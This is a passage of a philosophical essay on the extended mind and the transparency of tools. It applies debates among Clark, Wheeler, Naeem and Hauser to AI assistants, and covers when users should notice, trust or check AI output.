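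This reasoning goes from where the boundary seems to be to where it is, a step Clark himself warned against in 2008. The feeling of a boundary can mislead. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) suggests that people who repeatedly question a chatbot mistake the clarity of its answers for their own understanding, and then can't explain the subject without it. Adhikari bases this on the experience of writing a thesis rather than on data, but also draws on an experiment in which searching the internet led people to overestimate what they knew without it. A supporter of the extended mind might reply that people with a good search engine do know more than their brains contain. Even so, the participants misjudged where the knowledge was, which is what the feeling of a boundary is supposed to reveal.

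The condition also implies that minds change size from moment to moment. Wheeler accepts this, and says that when a tool breaks and its user notices it, her mind shrinks back to her skin. Smart and colleagues think he has cause and effect the wrong way round. Suppose a pen breaks while someone is doing long multiplication on paper. The pen stops being part of her calculating only because the calculating has stopped, which is also why she notices the pen.

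### Burdensome bodies, visible brains and falling blocks

Philosophers require tools to be transparent because they assume that a healthy person's body is transparent to her when she acts. Andrada questions this assumption, citing the philosopher Iris Young, who described how some women in modern Western societies experience their own bodies as burdens. If a person can notice her body when she acts and it is still hers, it is unclear why a tool should have to meet a higher standard.

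Andrada adds the case of people with speech disorders who talk through speech-generating devices, 15 to 25 times more slowly than natural speech, and for whom talking this way doesn't feel quick or effortless. She argues that philosophers should stop expecting extended thinking to feel like unaided thinking, not that the device is outside these people's minds. Her cases weaken the assumption that everyone's body and skills are normally transparent to them. But they concern moving and speaking, and a defender of the assumption might still insist that the processes that produce thought always go unnoticed.

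Facchin also denies this. He relies on Clark and Chalmers's parity principle: if something in the world does a job that people would readily call cognitive if it were done in the head, it is part of the cognitive process. Inner and outer parts must therefore meet the same requirements. Since a part inside the head can belong to a person's mind while she attends to it, a part outside the head can too.

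Facchin takes an example of an inner part that someone attends to from a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In the story, Dennett's brain is kept in a vat and controls his body by radio. Dennett goes to look at it, and he collapses when he switches off its transmitter. The brain he is looking at is therefore still doing his thinking. Facchin also gives a real example, neurofeedback, in which people watch a live recording of their own brain activity and learn to alter it. Nobody supposes that their brains stop being part of their minds while they do so.

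He then turns to standard examples of extended thinking in which people pay attention to the external thing. In 1994, David Kirsh and Paul Maglio reported that players of the video game Tetris rotate the falling shapes more often than placing them requires. The extra turns let players see where a shape would fit, which is quicker than imagining it. Clark and Chalmers treated this as thinking that takes place partly on the screen, though the players watch the shapes intently. Someone who multiplies 398 by 72 on paper also attends to the figures. She writes down 27,860 and 796 and adds them, and she would get the sum wrong if she ignored what she had written.

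Facchin came to the problem through Clark's later work, which combines the extended mind with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. On this theory, the brain gives more weight to signals it expects to be precise, and attention is this weighting. Clark suggests that the brain brings in a phone or laptop when it expects precise information from it. People would then attend to exactly the tools that extend their minds. Facchin thinks Clark should keep the theory and give up the transparency condition.

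Facchin also does not accept transparency as a reliable sign that a tool is part of the mind. Hammers and rakes are textbook cases of transparent use, but driving a nail is not thinking. Even if an organ in the head could drive nails, people would regard it as an odd sort of limb rather than part of the mind.

Smart and colleagues agree that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to be part of the mind, but they argue from what it is to be part of a mechanism. An engineer can establish that a piston is part of an engine without asking how anything feels. Some biologists hold that a spider's thinking extends into its web, and they can debate this without knowing whether spiders experience anything. If Otto were a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no experience, his notebook would explain his behaviour just as well. These comparisons assume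 that what counts as part of thinking is as clear as what counts as part of an engine, which defenders of embedded cognition would deny. Still, they show that anyone who uses experience to decide what is part of the mind needs a reason for treating minds differently from other mechanisms.

Smart and colleagues also explain why transparency has seemed so important. On their account, claims about extended thinking begin when people credit someone with an ability whose exercise depends partly on outside things. For example, people say that someone practised with pen and paper can do long multiplication, but if she is struggling with the pen, they ask whether she can use it at all. Skill leads people to give that credit, and skilled use also tends to be transparent. Transparency therefore accompanies extended thinking but doesn't determine where it occurs.

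### Employing a thing and noticing it

Naeem defends the transparency condition by revising it. Its critics and some of its defenders have taken transparency to mean that the user doesn't attend to the tool. Naeem thinks the important question is whether the user's use of the tool relies on attending to it. If it doesn't, the user can notice the tool any amount and still be using it transparently.

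Calculator use illustrates such reliance. A beginner has to work out which buttons to press before she can get her sum. Naeem describes a practised user as attending to the numbers (the content) and not to the physical thing that carries them (the vehicle). She doesn't perceive the world through the calculator, as she would through a cane, but a process that used to cross the boundary between her and the world now takes place entirely on her side. Naeem warns that anyone who looks for a new boundary further out will miss such cases.

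To separate using something from noticing it, Naeem imagines a scientist who scans her own brain and watches its activity on a monitor. Her brain is at the centre of her attention, but she is also using it to see the screen and think about what it shows, just as she used it before the scan. If the monitor showed another person's brain, everyone would agree that she was using her own transparently. If it showed her own brain but she believed it was someone else's, her experience might be exactly the same as if it really were. Since transparency is a matter of experience, Naeem concludes that the scientist uses her brain transparently even while she studies it.

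The same reply applies to Dennett at the vat, since he uses his brain to look at his brain. It also applies to external devices. When an experienced wearer of the camera and vibrators stands in front of a mirror, they perceive the device by using it.

If the scientist tries to suppress her alpha waves, a brain rhythm, by watching them on the monitor, her use of her brain is no longer transparent. She is controlling it through what she observes about it. It would be absurd to conclude that her brain is no longer part of her mind. Naeem avoids that result by applying the transparency condition to processes rather than objects. Many processes run through her brain, and only the one that manipulates the alpha waves relies on attention to the brain, so the others are unaffected.

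Naeem says something similar about Tetris, where a player uses one device both to find out how a shape would look when turned and to steer it into place. Naeem accepts that steering requires attention to the shape but suggests that the turning is transparent, and admits that only further experiments could support this. The only evidence given is that players seem unaware of why they make the extra turns. But a player can turn a shape without knowing why and still be looking at it, and it is hard to see how else she could learn whether it fits. Multiplication on paper suits Naeem's account better, because the writer attends to the numbers and not to the ink. A Tetris shape doesn't stand for anything else, so the player has no content to attend to instead.

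Occasional lapses in transparency matter less on some views of extension than on others. Otto's belief about the museum is a disposition, so he has it even when he isn't consulting the notebook. He can also be disposed to use the notebook transparently even if he sometimes struggles with his handwriting, just as a person can be in the habit of cycling to work and still sometimes take the bus. A single lapse puts the notebook outside the mind only on Wheeler's view, where the mind grows and shrinks with each use.

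Wheeler had already suggested that a brain could be both transparent and visible, which Facchin calls incoherent. Facchin counts a tool as transparent only if its user does not monitor it, attend to it or think about it in any way. They therefore disagree partly about what "transparent" means. If transparency excludes all noticing, the brain in the vat refutes the condition that a tool must be transparent to be part of the mind. If it excludes only use that relies on noticing, the condition may survive, but it no longer requires that tools go unnoticed. Under either definition, noticing a tool does not by itself put it outside the mind.

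### Noticing an AI assistant while working with it

This result also applies to a solicitor who drafts letters with a program that completes her sentences. She sees the suggestions in grey and knows where they come from, but this need not interrupt her, just as viewing the monitor doesn't interrupt the scientist's seeing. Suppose she has also learned that the program often gets dates wrong, so she looks up every date. Her use of the program for dates now relies on what she knows about it and, in Naeem's terms, isn't transparent. Her use of it for stock phrases still can be. A person can therefore use a tool fluently and scrutinize it within one piece of work, provided that she does so in different parts of the work.

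Naeem's argument shows only that this combination is possible. The scientist's brain keeps working whatever she looks at, whereas the solicitor has limited attention and must give some of it to the dates. Noticing a tool also involves much less than checking it. The scientist could watch her monitor all day without testing any belief her brain produces, and a user can see the words "generated by AI" above a paragraph without comparing the paragraph with anything.

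The wearer at the mirror might notice a loose strap, but a fault that blurs everything she perceives would blur the reflection too. Asking a chatbot whether its last answer was correct has a similar limit. A contradictory second answer would show the user that something was wrong, but a confirmation may come from the same error.

### Why Otto trusts his notebook

Going unnoticed is not the only thing philosophers have asked of a mind-extending tool. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers compare Otto with Inga, whose memory is normal. She remembers that the Museum of Modern Art in New York is on 53rd Street, he looks it up in his notebook, and both walk there. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make it natural to say that Otto already believed the address before he looked:

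- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief, since people might acquire beliefs by subliminal perception, but they considered the other three features crucial. They thought the internet would probably lack several of these features, except for someone unusually dependent on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

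Automatic endorsement is separate from transparency. The solicitor can stop noticing her program's interface and still doubt the sentences the program writes, and Otto can look hard at his handwriting and then believe whatever he reads.

Clark used the ease of Otto's access to answer the objection that, until he looks, Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. Clark replied that Otto consults the notebook as automatically as Inga consults her memory, so we don't need a belief about the notebook to explain his walk, just as we don't need a belief about her memory to explain hers. Smart and colleagues give a more direct reason why endorsement matters. If Otto read "53rd Street", suspected a mistake and walked somewhere else, the entry would no longer explain what he does, and nobody would have grounds for calling it his belief.

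A person can endorse information in this sense even if it is false. Clark and Chalmers also describe a Twin Otto, who once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. They say that he believes this, and he goes there. A notebook can thus be part of a person's mind and still contain errors, much as memory can.

### Whether using AI well rules out extension

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, apply the condition to large language models and conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Their argument runs as follows:

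1. A resource is part of its user's mind only if she automatically endorses what it delivers.
2. People should not automatically endorse what an AI system delivers.
3. So an AI system that someone uses well is not part of her mind.

The conclusion follows only if "automatically" means the same thing in both premises. It could mean that the user endorses the output *without exception*, whatever else she knows, or that she endorses it *by default*, unless something suggests it is wrong.

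If extension required endorsement without exception, ordinary memory would fail the test. Suppose Inga arrives at the address she remembers and finds a bank. She will doubt her memory, but it will still be part of her mind. By the parity principle, Otto must be able to doubt his notebook in the same circumstances without it ceasing to be part of his. Clark and Chalmers's wording fits this reading, because they say the notion of belief applies less and less clearly as the features go missing, not that it stops applying at the first exception.

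Philosophers disagree about how much Otto can doubt his notebook before it stops counting as part of his memory. Andrada suggests that attention might make Otto more diligent without depriving him of his extended memory. Clark argued in 2015 that the more Otto thinks about the notebook's reliability, the less it works like memory, because people don't usually examine the process of remembering. According to Smart and colleagues, Andrada later replied that a memory's job is to store information and supply it when it is relevant, and that a person can know how reliable her memory is while it does this. Clark's worry has some force if Otto verifies every entry before acting on it, but little if he verifies an entry only when he has reason to.

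The premise about AI also depends on the reading. Margondai and colleagues support it with research from 2024 in which language models' answers mostly came with confidence ratings of 80 to 100 per cent, whether or not they were right. Those models are old, but if the premise concerns endorsement without exception, it doesn't depend on a particular error rate. Users have reason to reject some of the output of a system that is sometimes wrong, and people shouldn't endorse even their own memories without exception.

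Endorsement by default is harder to rule out. It is reasonable when errors are rare, minor, or likely to be noticed before they do harm. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe a taxi driver who always has an AI navigation app running and doesn't question it while everything seems to go well. If the app sends her towards a closed road, she will see the barrier and stop trusting that instruction. If it sends her ten minutes out of her way, nothing will seem wrong, but the error is fairly minor. An invented court ruling in a legal brief is neither obvious nor minor, so a lawyer who accepted AI-supplied rulings by default would be careless.

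So no single reading makes both premises true for AI in general. Extension doesn't require endorsement without exception, and a person can sometimes use AI well while endorsing its output by default. The argument does succeed for uses in which errors matter and the output contains no sign of them. In those cases a careful person withholds belief until she has checked, so the system's answer is no more her belief than a stranger's remark would be. But the same person might trust a navigation app on the drive home as Otto trusts his notebook.

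Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a belief must have been endorsed earlier, but such endorsement helps to explain why trusting a chatbot seems much rasher than trusting a notebook. Otto doesn't need to check an entry because he judged it when he wrote it down, whereas nobody has judged a chatbot's new answer before its user reads it. Even if belief doesn't require earlier endorsement, it may be unwise to trust a source without it. By this measure, an assistant that finds passages in its user's own notes is closer to the notebook than one that writes a new answer. Margondai and colleagues mention that Clark, Smart and Clowes see a similarity between the extended mind and language models that retrieve documents before they answer.

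Clark discussed generative AI again in a 2025 paper and called for cognitive hygiene, roughly a set of good habits about what to trust and when. Such habits rule out endorsement without exception, but they allow endorsement by default if the user has learned where the default is safe. They also fit Twin Otto's point that someone may have good reason to check an assistant even if it is part of her mind, as she has with a memory that has let her down before.

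### AI extenders

Margondai and colleagues prefer the notion of a cognitive extender, which has no endorsement condition. In *AI Extenders* (2019), Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as something external, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person and improves her cognition, so that removing it takes away all of the improvement, and possibly more. An AI extender is one that uses AI. They write A[E] for a person A extended by E, and A + E for a person and a system that collaborate as two parties. An extender works as part of how one individual thinks and does not act on its own.

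The main example is translation. Someone who feeds a whole novel into a translation program and takes the result has outsourced the work. If she studies the result and picks up new turns of phrase, she has internalized them and no longer needs the program for them. If she works through the text with the program, learns where it fails and corrects sentences that make no sense, the program extends her. By this classification, an AI agent that receives a task and returns a finished product is not an extender, however often someone uses it.

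The translator closely checks what the program gives her, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect her to do better than either she or the program would alone. They argue this from the imagined case and do not test it. Margondai and colleagues report that in experiments, people paired with AI systems without much thought about how to combine them have often done worse than the better of the two alone, although most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's language models. The translator's advantage presumably depends on her knowing both languages well enough to recognise a bad sentence.

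Whether something is an extender or an outside service could matter in practice. Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that nobody should interfere with a person's extended mind without permission, or remove part of it because she can no longer pay. They also foresee that companies may use the idea to their advantage. If a doctor is merely "extended" by a diagnostic program, its maker can more easily hold her responsible for the program's mistakes.

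The definition depends mostly on coupling, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold admit has blurred boundaries. Its other condition, loss on removal, identifies dependence, not good use. Hernández-Orallo and Vold allow that a person may lose more than the extender gave her, because her own skill has declined in the meantime. Telakivi and colleagues' model of an AI-extended person is the taxi driver, who could barely find her way without the app. The definition counts both her and the translator as extended, although she accepts directions as long as nothing seems wrong and the translator looks for mistakes.

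## The argument against designing AI to go unnoticed

The taxi driver who follows her navigation app as long as nothing seems wrong is the sort of user who worries Michael Wheeler. An AI system can misjudge something without giving any sign of it, and he argues that designers make this more dangerous when they build the system to go unnoticed. Wheeler first made the argument in *The reappearing tool* and revised it in a second paper, which appeared in French in 2023. He does not number its steps, but they are roughly these:

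1. AI systems sometimes classify things differently from how their users would.
2. An AI system can become transparent in use.
3. Users do not give deliberate attention to what is transparent in use.
4. So when a transparent system classifies something differently from its user, the difference will sometimes steer her without her noticing.
5. Some of this steering will do harm that she could have prevented if she had noticed it.
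6. So designers should sometimes resist making AI systems transparent.

Step 5 is mostly implicit in Wheeler's papers, but the argument depends on it, because steering that does no harm, or that nobody could have prevented, gives designers no reason to change anything. The conclusion is also limited, since Wheeler doesn't object to hammers and doorknobs that go unnoticed, and he wants AI devices that people notice without having to stop work.

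### A headset and a shopping trolley

Wheeler's earlier example starts from a patent by James Kozloski of IBM for a device he calls a cognitive assistant. The device monitors what its owner does, learns the patterns of her life and predicts what information she needs. It then supplies the information or prompts her to remember it. Wheeler imagines a version that also classifies her situation and shows its classifications in her field of view, as Google's Glass headset was once expected to do. With practice, she might act on these classifications without noticing that they came from a device.

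Wheeler uses the term "divergent classification" for a case in which an AI system classifies something differently from how its user would. He expects the wearer to spot some of these in time, but thinks it just as likely that subtle changes will escape her until it is too late, including changes in how she classifies other people. Suppose the headset marks a visitor as hostile when she would have thought him shy. She might be a little colder to him and never learn why the meeting went badly.

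The later paper discusses the iCart, a supermarket trolley that researchers described in 2006. A display in its handle showed shoppers which of three health categories a product belonged to, and it changed how they shopped. Wheeler imagines a successor that has learned its categories from examples and shows them as colours. A shopper used to the colours would pick one packet over another without thinking about the display. If the trolley sorted a product differently from how she would have, she would buy it anyway. Wheeler admits that a few unhealthy snacks will alarm nobody, but he thinks it is a short step from there to decisions with serious moral consequences.

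J. Adam Carter, Andy Clark and Orestis Palermos give nearly the opposite advice in *New humans?* (2018), a chapter on knowledge and the extended mind. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, they write that mind-extending tools should "by-pass the epistemic gatekeepers of deliberate, conscious, slow, careful, agentive attention". They compare the best such tools to guests who can join a party without showing their invitations at the door.

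Clark (2015), in *What "extended me" knows*, describes a dilemma: the more a device seems to be part of someone's mind, the less it seems like something she could examine skillfully. He answers that much of the vetting happens outside awareness, as the brain continually predicts its input. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he still holds that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that fluidly incorporate outside resources. Clark and Wheeler agree that someone or something has to vet what a device delivers, but they disagree about whether the user has to do it deliberately.

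Wheeler also distinguishes his worry from that of the media theorist Mark Hansen, who argues that recent media influence people without their awareness because computers exchange data faster than anyone could consciously follow. If Hansen is right, a better interface would not let people notice the influence as it happened. Wheeler instead traces the problem to skilled, undisturbed use, which designers can change.

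### Whose beliefs the errors would be

Wheeler also worries about responsibility. The headset's classifications guide what its wearer does without her being aware of them, as her unconscious beliefs do. Wheeler concludes that if the extended mind thesis is true and the headset has become part of her mind, the classifications would be among her unconscious beliefs, and other people could presumably judge her for them in the same way. On this view, if the headset rated people with a certain accent as less trustworthy and she treated them accordingly, the prejudice would be hers, even if she would be appalled to discover it.

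He cannot reach this conclusion from transparency alone, since he does not regard transparency as sufficient for extension. Unlike an entry in Otto's notebook, the headset's verdict on the visitor influenced the wearer before anyone had judged it. If a belief must have been endorsed at some earlier time, which Clark and Chalmers left open, the verdict is not one of the wearer's beliefs.

The practical problem is the same whether or not an AI service counts as part of its user's mind. A recruiter who acts on biased ratings from an outside service has treated the applicants unfairly, and they can ask why she didn't check the ratings. If the service counts as part of her mind, she can no longer blame an outside source, but the applicants have still lost the jobs. The case for changing the design therefore rests on the harm in step 5, and Wheeler could drop the claim about unconscious beliefs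 without weakening that case.

### Whether current systems still diverge from people

Wheeler's technical evidence is a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. They took a neural network trained to recognize pictures of cars and made very small changes to the pixels in some of the car pictures. People could see no difference, but the network no longer classified the pictures as cars. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) explains that Szegedy's team searched for the changes that would most increase the network's error, and that pictures made to fool one network often fooled others.

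Developers can add altered pictures to the training data, but Wheeler compares this to flattening a lump under a carpet, which tends to reappear somewhere else. He was right that the problem would last, since *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that altered images still mislead leading models. But adversarial examples are weak evidence about everyday use, because somebody has to construct them, and few ordinary objects are designed to deceive an AI system. Naeem and Hauser point out in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?* (2024) that a system fooled by such examples may be reliable on nearly everything else. Wheeler's argument needs evidence that AI systems and people disagree about ordinary things.

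Several studies from 2026 provide evidence for Wheeler's argument. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared human raters with 18 models. The people were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions, at 76 per cent, and most accurate on questions about pictures, at 84 per cent. The models showed the reverse order, from 98 per cent on mathematics down to 83 per cent on pictures. The people and models were scored on overlapping but not identical sets of questions, though five of the models showed the same order on the full set. Logical deduction was hardest for people and almost always easy for models, which did badly at counting objects and reading text in images. At least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 questions that all four human raters solved, although that threshold is easy to meet with 18 models. A miscounted object is the kind of error that Wheeler's argument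 depends on, because a user who looked would see it at once.

Some of these failures may persist as models grow. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, note that models which handle both pictures and text struggle to tell whether two circles overlap or how many legs a three-legged chicken has. With the chicken, a model may rely more on its knowledge that chickens have two legs than on the picture. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the parts trained on images and the parts trained on text organise the world differently. They tested this with analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Every text model they tried had the right answer among its ten best guesses more than 75 per cent of the time, and every vision model less than 45 per cent. They argue that the mismatch comes from the data, since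 a picture and its caption contain different information, and that larger models will not remove it. The claim about larger models is a prediction, and the mismatch is between two parts of a model rather than between model and user, but it offers a reason why capable models keep failing at things people find simple.

Models and people also sort text differently. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people independently classified 179 examples of faulty reasoning by language models. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.659, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified the same examples, and its agreement with the two people was between 0.064 and 0.090. The wording of the model's instructions may explain part of the gap. Even so, the result comes close to what Wheeler describes, since the two people largely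 agreed on how to apply the categories and the model applied them differently.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) tested whether models could recognise which of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic human values a text expressed. The models chose the right value 68 per cent of the time and had it among their top three 89 per cent of the time. Different models made some of the same errors, such as confusing tradition with conformity, so a user who checks an answer with a second model may get the same mistake. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that models anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people, and that neither rewording the prompts nor using models that also process images closed the gap.

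Wheeler's own worry was about how a device might lead someone to classify other people, and the evidence on that is older and harder to interpret. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared how models and people evaluated a person in scenarios about a butcher, a construction worker and a firefighter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the person more harshly than the human participants did in all three, and GPT-4o did so in two. Newer models have since replaced both. It is also unclear who was right, because a harsher opinion of someone is not a plain mistake like miscounting a chicken's legs.

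Other studies find that models and people agree closely. According to *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), models' judgements of how similar objects are can predict people's classifications of those objects better than people's own similarity judgements do. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) examined everyday reasoning. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, a small model's answers matched those of individual participants as well as the participants matched one another. People and models also made some of the same mistakes when the researchers changed a single word in a problem. Wheeler's argument does not cover mistakes that user and machine share, because their answers don't diverge. These mistakes may be even harder to catch, because a user who checks the answer will agree with it.

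Step 1 is therefore true, though how far models diverge from people varies greatly with the task. But when a model classifies something differently from a person, the model isn't necessarily wrong. Wheeler himself says that these systems outperform human experts in many fields. If a model is better than its user at logical deduction, the user will usually be the one who is wrong when they disagree. A trolley that marks a sugary "health" bar red when the shopper thinks the bar is healthy steers her well. Step 5 should count only classifications that are wrong, or that the user would still reject after looking into the case properly.

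### Whether verdicts go unnoticed along with the device

One possible objection to step 2 is that a device sophisticated enough to judge a situation will always be conspicuous. Wheeler replies that people's brains classify and draw inferences all the time without their noticing. A headset, unlike a brain, is outside the wearer, who has to see or hear what it delivers, but a hammer is also outside the carpenter, who still stops noticing it. Wheeler concedes that assistants which hold a conversation, such as Siri and Alexa, are less likely to go unnoticed than a headset display. He claims only that nothing rules out transparency in smart devices, and he can't support a stronger claim because he argues mainly by analogy and has no study of people using such a headset.

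Step 3 is close to a definition if it concerns the device, but not if it concerns the device's verdict. The shopper who has stopped noticing the trolley's display still takes in its colours, just as a reader takes in words without noticing the ink. A wrong colour can influence her choice without her noticing only if she also treats green as a fact about the cereal rather than a judgement that could be mistaken. Wheeler assumes that smooth use makes her do this. It may often do so, but a solicitor can write fluently with an AI program and still look up every date it supplies.

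A shopper who stops to consider the colour still needs something to compare it with. If she knows that a cereal is full of sugar, she will see that green is wrong as soon as she thinks about it. Another shopper may use the trolley because she can't make sense of nutrition labels. The only classification of hers that the trolley's could differ from is the one she would reach if she learned more about food. Making the display more noticeable would help the first shopper a good deal but would hardly help the second.

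### Replies from Naeem and Hauser

Naeem and Hauser share some of Wheeler's concerns but think that people can use AI transparently and responsibly. Their main example is EarSpeak, an imaginary earpiece that names the objects in front of its blind wearer, Saira. After a year, she no longer notices the voice and is simply aware that there is a door ahead. Naeem and Hauser grant that nobody knows how far people can understand speech without attending to it, but a device that communicated by touch would serve their argument just as well.

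They first argue that unreliable tools tend not to become transparent. In their example, Amna buys an early EarSpeak that stays silent about doors. She keeps walking into them, so she has to pay attention whenever the device is quiet, and eventually decides to return it. In a variation, she can't return it, and learns to trust it when it speaks and to conclude nothing from its silence. After a while this takes no effort. The device is as unreliable as before, but her way of using it has become reliable, which is what matters for the beliefs she forms.

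Users keep noticing an unreliable tool only if they find out about its errors. Amna finds out quickly because walking into a door hurts. The shopper feels nothing comparable when her trolley misclassifies a cereal. If the trolley were wrong about one product in five, she might still use it for years, stop noticing it and remain satisfied.

Naeem and Hauser also argue that a person can use a tool transparently and still reflect on how reliable it is. In their story, Saira's EarSpeak later develops a fault and begins to miss tables. Saira, who is a computer engineer, studies its code and data and finds the problem. She can do this while taking a break from EarSpeak, or even use EarSpeak to examine the output of her analysis software.

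But Saira investigates because she has been bumping into tables, and most users could not read the code. Naeem and Hauser mention that other people can rely on expert testimony or a system's record. These help a user judge how often the system goes wrong, but not whether it is wrong this time.

Their main reply is that a malfunction can pull someone out of transparent use. Saira is standing in her kitchen, where she knows there is a table, and EarSpeak says nothing about it. She now notices the device, as the carpenter notices his hammer when its head comes loose. The same happens with the senses. A person who seems to see a lion in a dark city street doubts her eyes instead of concluding that a lion is there.

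Naeem and Hauser build this into an account of responsible use based on virtue reliabilism, the theory that knowledge comes from a person's reliable abilities. A user has *epistemic integration* with a tool when the process by which she forms beliefs with it is reliable and she is in a position to notice if it stops being reliable. She has only *metaphysical integration* when the tool has merely become part of how she thinks. Wheeler's headset wearer has metaphysical but not epistemic integration, and Naeem and Hauser propose adding the epistemic kind instead of making the headset more conspicuous.

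A user can reach epistemic integration by reflection or by long practice. Saira reflects by reading about how engineers correct EarSpeak's faults and in what conditions it works well, so she knows what failure would look like. Reflection is harder when a system's developers can't explain why it is reliable. A user who relies on practice forms many beliefs with the tool, and these become connected to her other beliefs. If the tool goes wrong, its output clashes with those other beliefs and she senses a problem, even while the tool itself goes unnoticed. Practice takes longer than reflection but doesn't require a theory of how the tool works. It resembles the unconscious vetting that Clark has in mind.

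The clash comes from what philosophers call a defeater, a reason to give up a belief. A *rebutting* defeater counts against the belief itself. If a surgical AI suggests cutting a vein that a cardiologist has learned to handle carefully, her training gives her a reason to reject the suggestion. An *undercutting* defeater counts against the belief's source. A flickering display, for example, is a reason to distrust a calculator. Most of Naeem and Hauser's recommendations would give users more defeaters. They want societies to keep training experts and to reserve expert systems for them, and the public to learn more about how AI fails. They also want companies to disclose how they trained their systems, and devices to display a confidence level and fail conspicuously. For example, an EarSpeak that shuts down at the first sign of trouble might be safer than one that keeps outputting guesses.

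### When the error gives no sign

All of this depends on the user encountering something that conflicts with the error, which doesn't always happen. In an example from Naeem and Hauser, Faiza, who knows little about marine biology, asks a chatbot where deep-sea creatures get their energy. She will reject the answer that they get it directly from the sun, because she knows the deep sea is dark, but she has no reason to doubt the answer that they eat certain rocks. In another example, someone alters a stop sign so slightly that only a computer is affected, and the computer reads it as a right-of-way sign. Either sign would be normal at a junction, so nothing seems wrong to a person who relies on the computer. EarSpeak might also miss one table in a hundred, too few for its wearer to find a pattern.

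Naeem and Hauser respond that a process can be reliable without being perfect, so a few false beliefs are regrettable but do not show that the user was irresponsible. If many signs have been altered, they think the remedy is to enforce laws against tampering, as societies already do to protect human drivers. They also accept that AI systems prone to many subtle errors should be noticeable during use.

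This last concession is Wheeler's conclusion restricted to one class of systems, since he too asks designers to resist transparency only sometimes. The remaining disagreement is about which systems belong to that class, which depends on how often a system errs and how people discover its errors. When a navigation device errs, its user soon reaches a barrier or a wrong street, but an employer who uses a program to rank job applicants may never learn that it rejected the best one.

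The appeal to reliability also changes the question, because epistemic integration concerns whether a user would notice a loss of reliability. If a system has always been wrong one time in a hundred, there is no loss to notice, and a user may be fully integrated with it and still act on every one of its errors. She is not to blame for her false beliefs, but a designer also has to consider what happens to her and to others when she acts on them.

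Wheeler's advice faces a similar difficulty, because attention reveals only some errors. An attentive reader can see that an assistant has put the wrong client's name in a letter, but she cannot detect a plausible invented statistic just by reading it. She has to compare the statistic with another source, as Faiza would have to look up the rocks. A conspicuous system helps her only if it prompts her to do this.

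### What fluent use is worth

Andrada and colleagues give a reason not to make AI systems conspicuous whenever errors are possible. They regard fluent action through a tool as part of a person's agency, not just a convenience. A writer who has to struggle with an obtrusive interface may never finish a thought. A designer who keeps interrupting her so that she can control the system also reduces her control over what she is writing.

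This shows that Wheeler's advice has a drawback, but not that the drawback always outweighs the benefit. Fluent action is valuable because it serves the person's aims. The shopper who wants healthy food but fluently fills her trolley with wrongly marked snacks fails at what she came to do. A pause over the display would have interrupted her, but it might have helped her get what she wanted.

Shakeri (2026) makes a more sweeping case for letting AI recede, drawing on Heidegger, as Wheeler's case against it does. *The Metaphysics We Train* argues that people should stop treating AI as an imperfect imitation of a person and regard it as ready-to-hand equipment, which is most authentic when it disappears into use. Shakeri argues that AI systems lack what Heidegger called care. Nothing is at stake for them, since they can't die or suffer the consequences of a bad decision. The human therefore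 supplies the purpose and bears the risk, while the machine supplies logic and computation. On this view, a chatbot that makes something up is an instrument out of calibration rather than a liar, and engineers should fix it with better training data, improved verification and tighter feedback.

Calling the error a fault of calibration does not help anyone detect it. A user feels a loose hammer head at the next blow, but a miscalibrated chatbot may produce sentences as smooth as before. Shakeri also insists that a human must make any decision with irreversible consequences, because only a human can suffer from being wrong. That person needs to know which parts of her reasoning came from the machine, so it can't go completely unnoticed. Shakeri wants data scientists, at least, to keep a critical distance and to read a model's statement as a product of the model's framework rather than as an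 authoritative fact. The same distance seems appropriate for the model's users when the stakes are high.

### Reliability against vigilance

How much a user loses by checking less carefully depends on how often the system is wrong. As an invented example, suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, a fraction *e* of them are wrong, and the user catches a fraction *c* of the errors. Then 1,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*) errors get through.

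| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 1% | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| 2% | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 1% | 80% | 8 | 2 |

Over 1,000 answers, a careful user of an assistant that is wrong 5 per cent of the time might let 10 errors through, while a careless user of one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time lets 8 through. The careless user catches a much smaller share of the errors but still ends up with fewer. Even if she caught none, only 10 would get through, the same number as for the careful user. So if a system becomes reliable enough as it becomes less noticeable, its users can be better off even though they check less.

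A smaller improvement in reliability can leave the user worse off. If the error rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent and she relaxes just as much, 16 errors get through instead of 10. To break even, she would still have to catch half of the system's errors. Experiments would have to establish whether real users relax this much, but the arithmetic shows that a system just good enough for people to stop checking it may be more dangerous than a less reliable one.

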